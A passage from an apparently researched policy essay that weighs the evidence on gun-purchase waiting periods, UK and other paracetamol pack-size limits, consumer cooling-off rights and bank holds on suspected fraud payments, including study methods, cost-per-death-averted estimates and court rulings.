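The main change was the statistical method. The draft used one by Callaway and Sant'Anna, which typically compares each group of adopting states with itself just before the law. The 2026 paper uses one by Borusyak, Jaravel and Spiess, which uses all the county records from years without a wait to predict what the suicide rate in adopting counties would have been without one. The estimated effect is the difference between the actual and predicted rates. Using more years can make the estimate more precise, but it relies more heavily on suicide rates in the counties having moved in parallel for decades. The sample also changed. Both versions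 cover 23 states, but the number of counties that adopted a wait during the period fell from 413 to 374, while the number that never had one rose from 870 to 932.

Hadah and colleagues report that several modern methods give broadly similar results in the same direction. They suggest that Callaway and Sant'Anna's method may give a different result because it averages the effects across states and years differently. That explanation is reasonable, but a finding is not very secure if its statistical significance depends on how the effects are averaged.

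Their results for repeal changed even more. In the draft, gun suicides fell slightly, though not significantly, after states repealed their waiting periods. In the 2026 paper, they rose by 4.5 per cent. The group of repealing states shrank from 13 to eight between the two versions.

The paper's results for other methods of suicide also suggest that something besides waiting periods affected suicide rates. Suicides without a gun fell significantly among men, older people and white people after states adopted waiting periods. After repeal, they rose by 12.6 per cent, nearly three times as much as gun suicides. A delay in buying a gun would not obviously cause either change. The authors acknowledge that states may have introduced mental health programmes or other laws at around the same time.

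One check on all these estimates is the share of gun suicides that involve a newly obtained gun. Edwards and colleagues cite a study in Tennessee and Washington in which about 5 per cent of gun suicides involved a gun obtained within the previous two weeks, and a smaller study in New Hampshire in which at least 8 per cent involved a gun bought or rented within the previous week. If those figures are typical, a waiting period that prevented every such death would reduce gun suicides by roughly 5 to 8 per cent. The estimates of 3 and 5 per cent are within that limit, although a 5 per cent reduction would require the wait to prevent nearly all of these deaths. The estimates of 12 and 13 per cent are too high unless waiting periods also reduce gun ownership over many years.

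### How long the wait needs to be

Edwards's team found no additional benefit from waits of a week or more, but they treat this result cautiously because few states changed the length of their waits. The shortest wait in their data was 48 hours, which is already much longer than most suicidal crises.

Hadah and colleagues disagree, estimating that each extra day reduces gun suicides by 0.74 per cent overall and by 22.5 per cent among people aged 55 and over. The second estimate cannot be right for waits of ordinary length, because five days at that rate would prevent more gun suicides among older people than occur. The overall estimate is more plausible but only marginally statistically significant. A wait of two or three days may therefore prevent most of the suicides that a waiting period can prevent, with much less inconvenience than a fortnight's wait.

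### Other guns and nearby states

A waiting period can fail because the person gets a gun elsewhere, most easily from their own home. Someone who bought a hunting rifle ten years ago can reach it during a crisis, so a delay on their next purchase offers little protection. Hadah's team admit that this makes their own results puzzling, since they found an especially large effect among white Americans, who are more likely to own guns already. They suggest that some people in crisis seek a particular new gun, but warn that the size of the estimate may reflect problems with the method.

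Edwards and colleagues found that delays had their largest effect on suicide in states with relatively few background checks per person, a rough sign of fewer gun sales. This pattern makes more sense, because a person in crisis there is less likely to have a gun or a neighbour who could lend one.

A buyer may also avoid a waiting period by crossing a state line. Arnold and Priestley found no significant fall in suicides in counties within 50 miles of a state without a waiting period, so the whole average benefit came from counties farther away. Dealers generally can't hand a handgun directly to someone from another state under federal law, so people near a border may instead buy a rifle or shotgun, find a private seller or borrow from relatives on the other side. The effect near borders may not be zero, but the pattern is consistent with a long drive deterring people in a crisis more than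 a short one. It suggests, as ICPSR notes in *Mandatory gun purchase waiting periods lower suicide rates* (2026), that a national or regional rule would work better than isolated state laws.

Some people may substitute another method of suicide for a gun, and the evidence on this is mixed. Edwards's team found no evidence of it, but in some of Luca's models, suicides by other means appeared to offset part of the fall in gun suicides. Partial substitution would still mean fewer deaths overall.

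### The wait or the check

The Brady Act introduced waiting periods and background checks together, but the two probably stop different people. A check for disqualifying records, such as a serious criminal conviction, might keep a gun from a violent offender, but many people in a sudden suicidal crisis would pass it. One would therefore expect checks to matter more for homicide and waiting periods to matter more for suicide.

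*Universal Background Checks, Permit Requirements, and Firearm Homicide Rates*, which covers 1976 to 2022, found no reduction in gun homicides where states required only a background check at the point of sale. Laws requiring a permit were associated with 18.3 per cent fewer gun homicides. A permit usually involves both a check and a delay, and often a trip to a government office, so this result doesn't show which part works. Schell and colleagues estimated that background checks reduced gun suicides by 4 per cent and waiting periods by 2 per cent, but both estimates were too uncertain to rank the two policies.

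The effect of a waiting period is easier to isolate when a state drops the wait but keeps the background check, as Wisconsin did in June 2015 when it repealed its 48-hour wait for handguns. Powell's *Imperfect Synthetic Controls* (2026) estimates that handgun suicides rose by about 30 per cent relative to what would otherwise have happened.

A synthetic control is a weighted average of other states, chosen to match the state under study before its law changed. Wisconsin often had the highest handgun suicide rate of the group, so no average of the others could match it well. Powell therefore built a synthetic control for every state, including some that contained Wisconsin. If the repeal raised deaths in Wisconsin, the rate in a synthetic Iowa that included Wisconsin would start to exceed the rate in the real Iowa. About nine-tenths of Powell's estimate comes from these indirect comparisons.

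The result is barely statistically significant, and a 30 per cent rise seems too large for the repeal of a two-day wait. Powell counted only deaths recorded as handgun suicides, so the percentage rise in all gun suicides would be smaller. The direction of the result is still useful evidence that waiting has an effect of its own, because background checks continued after the repeal.

### Purchases delayed per death averted

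A waiting period delays every purchase it covers in order to prevent a few deaths. The number of purchases delayed for each death prevented depends on how many guns people buy, how many of those purchases a new law would cover, and how many deaths it would prevent.

Arnold and Priestley calculated that about 870 fewer people would have died by gun suicide in 2019 if every state without a waiting period had adopted one, according to Healthcare Economist's *Do Gun-Purchase Waiting Periods Save Lives?* (2025). About 740 of those lives would have been saved in the adopting states. The other 130 were people who already lived under a waiting period but within 50 miles of a state without one.

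No public register records gun sales, but adjusted counts of federal background checks suggest about 13 million purchases in 2019. A reasonable guess is that 8 million of those were in states without a waiting period. If a new law delayed all 8 million, it would delay about 9,200 purchases for each death averted (8,000,000 ÷ 870). With a three-day wait, those 9,200 buyers would wait a combined 76 years.

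The table repeats the calculation for other estimates. Hadah and colleagues use the official value of preventing one death, $13.7 million. The last column divides this value by the number of purchases to give the most that a delay could cost the average buyer, in lost time and extra travel, before the costs outweighed the lives saved.

| Estimate | Deaths averted a year | Purchases delayed per death averted | Break-even cost per purchase |
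|---|---|---|---|
| Edwards and colleagues, gun suicide | 400 | 20,000 | about $700 |
| Arnold and Priestley, gun suicide | 870 | 9,200 | about $1,500 |
| Luca and colleagues, gun homicide | 910 | 8,800 | about $1,600 |
| Hadah and colleagues, gun suicide | 3,000 | 4,300 | about $3,200 |

The last row uses all 13 million purchases because the figure of 3,000 deaths comes from applying the effect to the entire American population, including people in states that already have a wait. The homicide row is no more reliable than Luca's disputed figure of 17 per cent. All the results are proportional to the assumed number of purchases, and the deaths come from slightly different years.

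For most buyers, a second trip to the shop costs far less than even $700. A waiting period therefore looks worthwhile on average if the suicide estimates are roughly right, even though it would prevent only about one death per 9,200 delayed purchases. That low rate is tolerable because the delay is short and the buyer still gets the gun.

### Buyers who need a gun quickly

Average effects don't show what happens to the people for whom a few days matter most. If a woman decides to buy a gun because her former husband has just left prison and has threatened to kill her, a seven-day wait leaves her without one during what may be the most dangerous week. Telling her that the law saves lives overall is not much of an answer, since she bears the risk so that a stranger may survive a crisis.

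None of these studies counts people who were killed while waiting for a gun. Homicides did not rise, including killings by partners in Edwards's data, which suggests that there are few such deaths, but a handful a year would be too few to detect in national figures.

By a rough calculation, a seven-day wait would cause as many deaths as it prevents only if one in every 9,200 buyers were killed during that week because they didn't have the gun. That is about 11 per 100,000, some 95 times the American weekly homicide rate of roughly 0.12 per 100,000 (about 6 per 100,000 a year). Some buyers face unusually high risks, but the average buyer would have to face a risk this high, and the new gun would have to prevent every killing.

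A law with exceptions can still treat threatened people better than a uniform wait does. Minnesota lets the police waive its wait for a buyer whose life is under threat, but this works only if the police answer quickly and believe the buyer. Florida waives its wait for people with a permit to carry a gun, as Guns & Ammo (2020) notes. This exempts many buyers who probably own a gun already, so a wait would do little to protect them.

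A third possibility is to make waiting voluntary. Fredrick Vars, one of Edwards's co-authors, has proposed letting people sign up in advance for a delay on their own purchases. This wouldn't burden anyone who objected to waiting, but it relies on people anticipating a crisis while they feel well, and they tend to be bad at that.

Waiting periods are fairly popular despite their drawbacks. Edwards's team cite a poll in which 74 per cent of people without guns and half of the members of the National Rifle Association, the main American gun-rights group, supported a five-day wait.

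### Waiting periods in court

In *New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. Bruen* (2022), the U.S. Supreme Court told judges to ask whether the Second Amendment, which protects the right to keep and bear arms, covers what a person wants to do. If it does, the government must show that its law fits the country's historical tradition of gun regulation. Courts therefore do not weigh the lives a waiting period saves against the buyers it delays, and evidence that a law works is largely irrelevant.

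In *Ortega v. Grisham*, the Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court for New Mexico and five other states, ruled in August 2025 that New Mexico's seven-day waiting period was probably unconstitutional. Two of the three judges reasoned that a right to keep guns would mean little without a right to acquire them. New Mexico compared its law to old rules that kept guns from drunk people. The majority replied that those rules restricted only people who were actually drunk, while a waiting period treats every buyer as if they might be acting on strong emotion. The third judge would have upheld the wait as an ordinary condition on commercial sales, a kind of rule the Supreme Court has called presumptively lawful. In December 2025 the full court declined to rehear the case.

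The First Circuit, which covers Maine, reached a different conclusion about that state's 72-hour wait. The two rulings make waiting periods more legally secure in New England than in the Mountain West. Disagreement between appeals courts is also one of the main reasons the Supreme Court takes up a question.

The *Ortega* majority objected to a wait that continued after a buyer had passed the background check. By its reasoning, a state can more easily defend a delay that lasts only as long as the check. The evidence on suicide favours a wait that continues after the check, because a person in crisis may pass an instant check and still need the extra days.

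## Limits on paracetamol pack sizes

A quantity cap lets buyers have a limited amount immediately, instead of delaying the whole purchase as a waiting period does. The best-studied cap is a British rule on paracetamol, the painkiller called acetaminophen in the US. An overdose can cause fatal liver damage, and paracetamol is the drug people in the UK most often use to poison themselves. Since September 1998, the rule has limited packs to 16 tablets in ordinary shops, down from 24, and to 32 in pharmacies, which previously had no limit.

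The rule could work even though anyone can buy another pack at the next shop. Researchers who had interviewed patients before 1998 knew that many overdoses were impulsive and involved tablets already in the house. With smaller packs, a person who took all the tablets at home would probably take fewer. Getting more would mean going out, perhaps to several shops, and the crisis might pass in the meantime.

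The government put the same limits on aspirin so that people wouldn't switch to it. The law also capped the total a customer could buy in one purchase, but this cap was much higher, and retailers voluntarily agreed to a lower one. Much of the policy therefore depended on shops' cooperation.

### Where the tablets come from

Most people who poison themselves with paracetamol seem to use tablets they already have at home. Brand, Bale and colleagues (2024), in *Self-poisoning with paracetamol in England*, asked 127 patients at an Oxford hospital where they had got their tablets, and 77 per cent had used only tablets from home. The 17 per cent who had bought tablets specially had stronger suicidal intent and took about twice as much. Smaller household supplies therefore protect the larger group, while the limit on each purchase matters most to a smaller group in greater danger.

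Gunnell, Hawton and Bennewith (2013), in *A multicentre programme of clinical and public health research*, report on earlier interviews with 60 Oxford patients who had taken larger overdoses. Half had acted within an hour of first thinking about it, and 53 per cent already had tablets at home. Yet about 90 per cent said they would still have taken an overdose if the packs had been smaller, which seems at first to count against the policy.

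They may well have been right, but 58 per cent had also taken every tablet available to them. A smaller supply could have made those overdoses less dangerous even if it prevented none of them. The study also excluded anyone who had taken a small overdose, so it missed people for whom the pack limits might already have worked.

### Projecting the old trend forward

Unlike the American gun laws, the 1998 law covered the whole country at once, so researchers had no unaffected regions for comparison. Many used *interrupted time series analysis* instead. In this method, researchers fit a line to the number of deaths before a law, extend it past the date of the change, and compare it with the actual number of deaths afterwards. If a country had 100, 103 and 106 deaths in the three years before a law, the line predicts 109 in the next year. If 90 people die that year, researchers credit the law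 with preventing 19 deaths.

A common version of the model is:

deaths = β₀ + β₁ × time + β₂ × law + β₃ × time since the law + error

*Law* is 0 before the change and 1 after it. β₀ is the number of deaths at the start, and β₁ is the trend before the law. β₂ measures any sudden step when the law takes effect, and β₃ measures any change in the trend afterwards. A step is usually better evidence of the law's effect than a change in trend, because better hospital care or a happier population would tend to lower deaths gradually.

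*UK legislation on analgesic packs* (Hawton, Simkin and colleagues, 2004) found that deaths from paracetamol and salicylates, the family of drugs that includes aspirin, fell by 22 per cent in the first year after the law limited pack sizes and stayed lower for the next two. The team estimated that the law had prevented 199 deaths in three years, 118 of them from paracetamol. Admissions for paracetamol poisoning at six liver units fell from 349 a year to 230, and liver transplants fell from 32 a year to about 21.

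After the law limited pack sizes in Britain, the average pack of paracetamol shrank from 35 tablets to 24, but customers bought more packs, and annual sales rose from 520 million tablets to 580 million. Hospitals saw 15 per cent fewer paracetamol overdoses in the first year and no reduction after that, although large overdoses were down by a fifth in the second and third years. This is what one would expect if the law worked mainly by reducing how much paracetamol people had to hand.

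### Was the fall special to paracetamol?

Deaths from paracetamol might have fallen even without the law. Morgan, Griffiths and Majeed (2007), in *Interrupted Time-Series Analysis of Regulations to Reduce Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Poisoning*, tested this by comparing paracetamol deaths with deaths that the law should have affected less or not at all, using death records for England and Wales from 1993 to 2004. The paracetamol death rate rose from 8.1 per million people in 1993 to a peak of 8.8 in 1997, then fell to 5.3 by 2004, with a clear step down after the law.

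Morgan's team then divided the death rate for each comparison group by the rate for paracetamol. If the law had a special effect, paracetamol deaths should have fallen further than the others, causing the ratio to jump. The ratio did not jump for aspirin or antidepressants. The team concluded that there was little evidence of a greater fall in paracetamol deaths than in other drug poisonings or in suicides by other means.

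Their own results fit only part of that conclusion. The ratio for suicides without drugs jumped because paracetamol deaths had dropped suddenly and those suicides had not. Deaths from compound medicines, which combine paracetamol with another drug, also fell less than paracetamol deaths at first, though they fell faster later. Two of the four comparisons therefore suggested a change specific to paracetamol.

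Buckley and Gunnell replied to the study in *Does Restricting Pack Size of Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Reduce Suicides?* (2007), published alongside it. They pointed out that aspirin was a poor comparison because the same law had restricted it, so a similar fall in aspirin deaths could even suggest that the law had worked. Antidepressants were a better comparison, but doctors had been moving patients to newer ones that were less dangerous in overdose. Some deaths recorded under compound medicines may also have involved ordinary paracetamol. Even the general suicide rate was an unreliable comparison because cleaner car exhausts had probably reduced it.

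Buckley and Gunnell also objected to treating a statistically insignificant difference as a sign that the law had failed. Average deaths had fallen from 212 a year to 154. Morgan's team could not rule out chance or a wider trend as the cause, but that doesn't show that the law had no effect. The objections to the comparison groups don't show that it worked, either.

### How the baseline changes the answer

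Six years later, Hawton, Bergen, Gunnell and colleagues (2013) returned to the question in *Long term effect of reduced pack sizes of paracetamol on poisoning deaths*, using data up to the end of 2009. They counted suicides and deaths of undetermined intent in England and Wales that involved paracetamol alone, with or without alcohol. Compared with the projected trend, there were 17 fewer deaths every three months, a reduction of 43 per cent, or 765 fewer deaths over eleven and a quarter years.

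That figure assumes that deaths would have kept rising as they had between 1993 and 1998. Hawton's team therefore also tried the more cautious assumption that deaths would have stayed at their 1998 level, and found a fall of 35 per cent. Deaths from other drugs, however, ended up 25 per cent below their own projected trend, and paracetamol deaths might have fallen by as much without the law.

| Assumed deaths without the law | Reduction credited to the law | Deaths prevented by the end of 2009 |
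|---|---|---|
| Earlier rise continues | 43% | 765 |
| Deaths stay at their 1998 level | 35% | about 550 |
| Deaths fall 25% below trend, like those from other drugs | about 24% | about 320 |

The last two death totals and the 24 per cent are rough calculations from the study's figures. Hawton's team adjusted more formally for other poisonings, and their estimate hardly changed. But their adjustment depends partly on whether paracetamol deaths had risen and fallen with other poisonings from quarter to quarter, while the last row is based on the assumption that both would have followed the same long-term decline without the limits.

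The choice of starting year can make the law look even more effective. The review *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates* lists 149 paracetamol suicides in 1997 and 69 in 2009, a fall of 54 per cent. But 1997 was the peak in Morgan's data, and deaths often drop back after an unusually bad year.

Smaller packs began to appear in January 1998, nine months before the law required them. When Hawton's team moved the break in their model to that month, the overall reduction remained but the sudden step disappeared. This weakens the case for the law, since the step was the best evidence against a gradual cause such as better treatment. Intensive care for liver failure was improving throughout the period, and hospitals have an antidote to paracetamol that works best if the patient arrives before feeling ill.

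The results for liver disease depend even more on the projection. Registrations for a liver transplant because of paracetamol were 61 per cent below the projected trend, at about 7 a quarter instead of 18. But the 2004 study had counted only 43 a year before the law, or about 11 a quarter, in a slightly different set of hospitals. The figure of 18 therefore assumes a steep rise, which the team estimated from less than four years of data and extended for more than eleven. With the flat baseline, the fall was no longer statistically significant. Actual transplants did not fall significantly under the main method, which gave an estimate of 3 fewer a quarter, with a range from 12 fewer to 6 more.

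The law probably saved lives, since even the harshest of these baselines leaves a reduction of about a quarter. It's much less certain that the law saved as many as 765. *Pack size and paracetamol overdose* (2014), a commentary in Clinical Toxicology, reviewed the recent research and judged that the effects had been small.

### Scotland, Ireland, Denmark and Australia

The same law seems to have achieved less in Scotland. Bateman and Gorman's *Legislation Restricting Paracetamol Sales and Patterns of Self-Harm and Death* found that paracetamol's share of deaths in hospital rose by about a third after 1998. This result does not support the law, but a modest benefit would be hard to detect, because most Scottish deaths associated with paracetamol involved a prescription compound, which limits on shop packs could not affect, and Scotland has only about a tenth of the population of England and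 Wales. According to *Still dealing with paracetamol overdoses*, Scottish hospitals still admit about 5,800 people a year for paracetamol poisoning, including accidents.

Ireland went further in October 2001, limiting packs to 12 tablets in ordinary shops and 24 in pharmacies, with one pack per purchase. *Pack-size legislation reduces severity of paracetamol overdoses in Ireland* (2006) compared cases reported to a poisons centre in the two years before and after the change, and found that people took fewer tablets afterwards. If smaller packs always meant smaller overdoses, Irish overdoses should also have been smaller than English ones.

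Hawton, Bergen and colleagues (2011), in *Impact of different pack sizes of paracetamol*, compared more than 8,000 non-fatal overdoses in the UK and Ireland between 2002 and 2007 and found no significant difference in overall size. Irish packs were smaller, but patients there used about a quarter more of them. Perhaps they had more packs at home, or shops were more willing to sell several at once. Hospital fees in Ireland may also have kept people with smaller overdoses away, which would make the average Irish overdose look larger than it was.

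Denmark banned sales of non-opioid painkillers to under-18s in 2011 and limited the size of pharmacy packs in 2013. Morthorst, Erlangsen and colleagues, in *Restriction of non-opioid analgesics sold over-the-counter in Denmark*, found that poisonings fell by 18.5 per cent immediately after the pack limit, and that cases with blood-test signs of liver failure fell by 40 per cent. Poisonings with other medicines, such as psychiatric drugs, fell by similar amounts, so something else may have been reducing poisonings in general. The larger fall in severe cases is more encouraging, because a limit on quantity should reduce the severity of overdoses more than their number.

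In February 2025 Australia's medicines regulator, the TGA, cut the largest pack in ordinary shops from 20 tablets to 16, and the largest that pharmacies could sell without a pharmacist's supervision from 100 to 50. Chidiac, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *A comprehensive overview of paracetamol poisoning admissions and long-term outcomes*, describe the changes as too recent for a full evaluation. In their data, which come from New South Wales before the change, more than a fifth of the people who had intentionally poisoned themselves with paracetamol did so again. The team expect pack limits to make some overdoses less severe but not to prevent this repetition, which they attribute to mental illness and drug or alcohol problems. Reckitt Benckiser, which sells painkillers, paid for part of the research.

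The broader evidence is similar. *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction* (Steeg, Ledden and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 systematic reviews and concluded that pack limits had reduced hospital admissions for self-poisoning, but that results for deaths were mixed. Much of this evidence came from one review of British studies, most of which followed patients for only a year or two. Those studies could have missed the pattern in longer records, in which overdoses soon returned to their earlier number while deaths stayed lower.

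### Shops that sell too much

A cap on pack size does little if shops will sell one customer many packs. In a London study cited by Buckley and Gunnell, 46 per cent of overdose patients had bought paracetamol in ways that broke the spirit of the rules. Buckley and Gunnell therefore blamed the modest results on poor enforcement rather than on the idea of limiting pack sizes. Evidence from Ireland partly supports them. After the Irish law took effect, researchers visiting shops in Dublin were able to buy more than the legal limit in half of the pharmacies and most of the other outlets. Little had changed when they returned a year later.

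English shops seem to have done better, though far from perfectly. Ten of the 60 patients in Gunnell's interviews had tried to buy more than the recommended amount in one purchase, and four succeeded. Nine others mentioned that they knew about the limit and had split their purchases. Cashiers could not have prevented this without a record of what each customer had bought elsewhere.

One of the four had bought a large quantity from an online pharmacy. The researchers reported this to the regulator, and the pharmacy then capped its orders. An online seller can enforce a limit more consistently than a tired cashier, because its software can refuse the order every time. Buying online removes the walk to the shop, but the buyer has to wait for a delivery.

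Chemist and Druggist's *Pharmacists call for tighter control of paracetamol sales* reports that, after the 2013 study, pharmacists' organisations asked for stricter enforcement of the official guidance limiting each purchase to two packs. Others want smaller packs. Brand and colleagues note that the UK now has the most generous limits of any European country with such a law. The Irish results suggest that smaller packs would achieve little unless sales were supervised.

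### The cost to people in pain

Most customers will barely notice a pack limit. Two researchers at Australia's National Drug and Alcohol Research Centre told The New Daily (2024) that the cut in supermarket packs amounted to two fewer doses. The change affects people who take paracetamol every day for chronic pain more, because the pharmacy pack available on the shelf has halved in size. They can still buy up to 100 tablets, but only with a pharmacist involved. CreakyJoints Australia, a group for people with arthritis, notes that ordinary tablets must now come in blister packs instead of screw-top jars. For someone with painful fingers, pushing out each tablet may be a worse nuisance than an extra trip to buy more.

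Exceptions for these patients also carry a risk. Three people in Gunnell's study had large boxes at home because a doctor had prescribed them after an operation or for back pain. Limits on shop sales don't affect prescribed supplies. Pharmacists could ask regular users to store tablets securely, particularly if someone else in the house has harmed themselves before.

Pack limits might also have pushed people towards anti-inflammatory painkillers, which can cause stomach bleeding. Gunnell's team found that doctors prescribed more of these after 1998, but the rise was gradual, and prescriptions for other painkillers also rose. Admissions for bleeding rose slightly straight after the law and then declined. The researchers found no convincing evidence of lasting harm, though they had no figures for non-prescription sales.

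British sales figures allow a rough estimate of the total inconvenience. Selling 580 million tablets a year in packs of 24 instead of 35 takes about 7.6 million extra packs, of which about 6.8 million would be sold in England and Wales. If the law prevented 765 deaths in eleven and a quarter years, or 68 a year, customers bought about 100,000 extra packs for each death prevented. Using the baseline in the table that gives the fewest deaths prevented, the figure is about 240,000. Many of the extra packs were bought together with another, which caused little inconvenience. Even if each one took five minutes to buy, 100,000 of them would take just under a year of shoppers' time for each life saved, spread over a great many people.

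### When a small obstacle is enough

A cap this mild works only when people act on impulse, because someone who plans a suicide attempt days ahead can visit several shops.

A limit like the one on pack sizes also works only if the person depends on a limited stock and the harm grows with the amount. The British law reduced the supply people typically had at home, so many ran out sooner. Information from an AI assistant doesn't run out, so a limit of ten answers a day offers no protection if one answer is enough to cause harm. A cap makes more sense for harms that need volume, such as sending thousands of fraudulent emails. Even then, it has to apply to the person and not only to the account, because otherwise the person can open a second account, just as a buyer can get more paracetamol at a second shop.

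Finally, the alternative has to be less deadly. After the British law, overdoses of ibuprofen, another common painkiller, rose by 27 per cent in the second and third years, so some people probably did switch. Hawton and colleagues found that this had little or no effect on deaths. The law could still save lives because ibuprofen overdoses kill so few people. Had people switched to something more dangerous than paracetamol, the law could have increased deaths. An assistant that limits a distressed user's questions could do the same if the user turns instead to a forum where strangers encourage suicide.

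## Cooling-off laws and mandatory delays in other decisions

A cooling-off right helps only people who regret a hasty decision, act before the deadline and can still undo what they did. A waiting period doesn't depend on these conditions because it comes before the decision takes effect.

In 1968 the US House of Representatives voted to make lenders give borrowers the terms of a loan secured on their home three days before it took effect. According to *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods* (Sovern, 2014), negotiators working on the final bill replaced this with a right to cancel within three days afterwards, and their report gave no reason. A borrower who did nothing for three days would have no loan under the House version but would have one under the final version.

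### The American and European cancellation rights

American lawmakers began adopting cooling-off rights in the 1960s because of door-to-door salesmen. Asking a salesman to leave your home is harder than walking out of a shop. The FTC, the federal consumer protection agency, now gives buyers until midnight on the third business day to cancel, without giving a reason, a sale made at their home or workplace, or at a temporary site such as a hotel room. The seller must tell them about this right and give them two copies of a cancellation form, one of which the buyer can sign and mail to cancel. The rule doesn't cover home sales under $25, sales made entirely online or by phone, or purchases needed to meet an emergency.

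The European Union's Consumer Rights Directive is more generous, usually giving consumers 14 days to withdraw from purchases made online, by phone or on the doorstep (EUR-Lex, 2022). For goods, the period starts when buyers receive them rather than when they sign, so buyers can examine what they bought. They must pay for any loss of value if they do more than check what it is and how it works.

Many people discover a bad purchase only when it arrives. In a 1981 survey for the FTC, 82 per cent of buyers covered by the American rule said they had received the item after the three-day cooling-off period had ended. In that time they could recover from the sales talk, but they could not inspect what they had bought.

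Since 19 June 2026, European traders who sell through a website or app have also had to provide a withdrawal button (De Smedt, *New EU rules on withdrawing from online contracts*). The suggested label is "withdraw from contract here" (legal text on EU Monitor). According to Hogan Lovells' *EU consumer protection law update*, the aim is to make leaving a contract as easy as entering one. In the United States, someone who buys a vacuum cleaner at the door still has to cancel by mail.

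### How rarely buyers cancel

Very few Americans use their right to cancel. In 2010 Sovern's assistants called 1,875 businesses, mostly home improvement contractors, and 155 of the 200 that took part said they gave customers a written cancellation notice. Of those 155, 35 per cent said no customer ever cancelled within three days, and another 29 per cent said fewer than one in a hundred did. Only 3 per cent said a tenth or more did. For comparison, American shops took back goods worth nearly 9 per cent of their sales in 2012, though that figure includes unwanted gifts and fraud.

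Older studies had similar results. None of the buyers in the 1981 survey had used the rule. Executives interviewed that year for another FTC study estimated that customers cancelled 0.3 per cent of contracts within three days.

Low use doesn't prove that the right is worthless. Most buyers in the 1981 survey were very satisfied, so they had no reason to cancel. Many companies had also allowed cancellations before the FTC required it. Interviewed for Marketplace's *Cooling-off periods give consumers certain rights to change their mind* (2024), Sovern suggested that sellers might also offer better deals because they know customers can back out. But Sovern seems right to doubt, in the 2014 article, that dishonest sellers would fear cancellations when they almost never happen.

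Contractors who agreed to answer the survey may also be more honest than average, and so have fewer customers who want to cancel. Only about one in nine of the businesses called took part, and the survey could not cover pure door-to-door sellers because hardly any remain.

### Why people don't change their minds

Poor notice explains part of the pattern. Among sellers who handed over the form without mentioning it, 53 per cent said nobody ever cancelled, compared with 27 per cent of those who also told customers about their right to cancel. One contractor explained that mentioning it might "induce a cancellation". Sellers chose whether to mention the right, so those who did may have differed in other ways, perhaps by being more relaxed about cancellations. Still, telling customers aloud takes little effort and reaches people who never read contracts.

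Even when sellers told customers about their right to cancel, fewer than half of those sellers reported a cancellation rate of 1 per cent or more. Sovern suggests several psychological reasons. People quickly become attached to things. In one experiment, researchers gave some people a mug and others a chocolate bar, and about nine in ten in each group refused to swap. People also tend to leave things as they are and to look for reasons to believe they chose well. Embarrassment may matter too. In the 1981 survey, 27 per cent of the less satisfied buyers said they hadn't wanted to offend the salesperson, although there were only 28 such buyers.

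Harrison's *Cooling-off periods for consumers don't work* reports similar inertia in research at Deakin University in Australia. People who were offered a cooling-off period did not change their minds, even when they considered the alternative better. Around 30 per cent responded only when the seller contacted them to ask whether they still wanted to opt in.

A cooling-off right may make the original mistake more likely. A hesitant buyer can sign expecting to cancel later, and then never do so. Nearly a third of the contractors who answered the question thought the right made people more willing to buy. The economist Richard Thaler similarly argued that customers offered a money-back guarantee take the product home thinking they have little to lose, but two weeks later giving it up feels like a loss.

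The hot-cold empathy gap may also play a part, since a buyer under pressure can't easily foresee how little urgency they will feel once the pressure is gone.

### The economic case

Rekaiti and Van den Bergh (2000), two law and economics scholars whom Sovern quotes at length, offer three reasons for a cooling-off right. A buyer under pressure may not act rationally, a door-to-door salesman faces no competitors in the buyer's home, and the seller knows more about the product. A few days can help with each problem by giving the buyer time to calm down, compare prices and ask a neighbour about the product.

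They also explain how a few alert customers could protect everyone else. If enough of them cancel bad deals, the seller gains by improving the product, which also benefits inattentive buyers. If too few cancel, the seller earns more by refunding them and continuing to sell poor goods to the rest. Cancellation rates of under 1 per cent suggest that too few customers cancel to give most sellers a reason to improve.

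The right to cancel also has drawbacks. Sellers may wait until the deadline has passed before they deliver, and may raise prices to cover the uncertainty. *The unintended consequence of doorstep consumer protection* (Hoeppner, 2014) discusses moral hazard, which arises here when buyers are careless with goods or exploit the right because the seller bears the cost. In the 1960s, businesses told Congress that the right would destroy their industry, but more than four-fifths of the businesses that later answered Sovern's question on costs said it had cost them nothing or very little.

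Camerer, Issacharoff and colleagues (2003), in *Regulation for Conservatives*, offer a way to weigh these effects. They call a rule "asymmetrically paternalistic" if it greatly helps people who would make a mistake and costs everyone else little. In their framework, a rule is worth having when

p × B − (1 − p) × C − I + ΔΠ > 0

Here *p* is the share of people who would otherwise make the mistake, *B* is the average benefit to them, *C* is the average cost to everyone else, *I* is the cost of running the rule, and ΔΠ is the change in firms' profits.

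Suppose that 1,000 householders agree to buy a new roof, and 20 of them are making a mistake that will cost $2,000 each. A compulsory wait that prevented all 20 mistakes would save $40,000. The other 980 would have to wait too, so, leaving aside the last two terms, the rule is worthwhile only if waiting costs each of them less than about $41. It may cost less than that in dry weather, but not when the roof is leaking. A right to cancel costs the 980 almost nothing, but if only five of the 20 use it, it saves $10,000. The choice between the two rules therefore depends on how many people would cancel in time and how much a delay would hurt the rest.

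### Delays that break another person's hold

A right to cancel can help after a doorstep sale, because the salesman eventually leaves and the buyer can reconsider. It comes too late in phone fraud, where the caller may stay on the line until the money has gone and the victim often can't get it back. Three recent safeguards use a waiting period instead.

Since 30 October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a suspicious outgoing payment for up to four business days, according to the FCA, the UK's financial regulator. The rule is for "authorised push payment" fraud, in which a criminal tricks someone into sending money. Regulation Tomorrow's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024) sets out the conditions. The bank must have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by someone other than the payer, and must establish them by the end of the next business day. It must also need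 the extra time to contact the customer or another relevant party, and it can't hold the payment longer than necessary. According to FIN's *FCA updates payments and e-money Approach Document*, the FCA expects the suspicion to have an objective factual basis.

EMM Legal's *The new Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 gives banks more time* quotes a minister as saying that the extra time would help banks and police reach victims and "break the fraudster's spell". The delay therefore helps mainly by giving them time to talk to the customer. A customer told to move their savings by a fraudster posing as the police may be calm but mistaken, and would send the money just as willingly a few days later if nobody called.

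A four-day hold suits some frauds better than others. PYMNTS's *Fraud Trends Put Fragmented Defenses Under Pressure* (2026) reports that 43 per cent of scam victims who pay do so within an hour, while a substantial share of scams develop over weeks. Four days is ample time for people who would have paid within an hour to reconsider. Someone who has spent two months in a fake romance will probably still believe in it when the hold ends, so the bank will have to persuade them that it is a scam.

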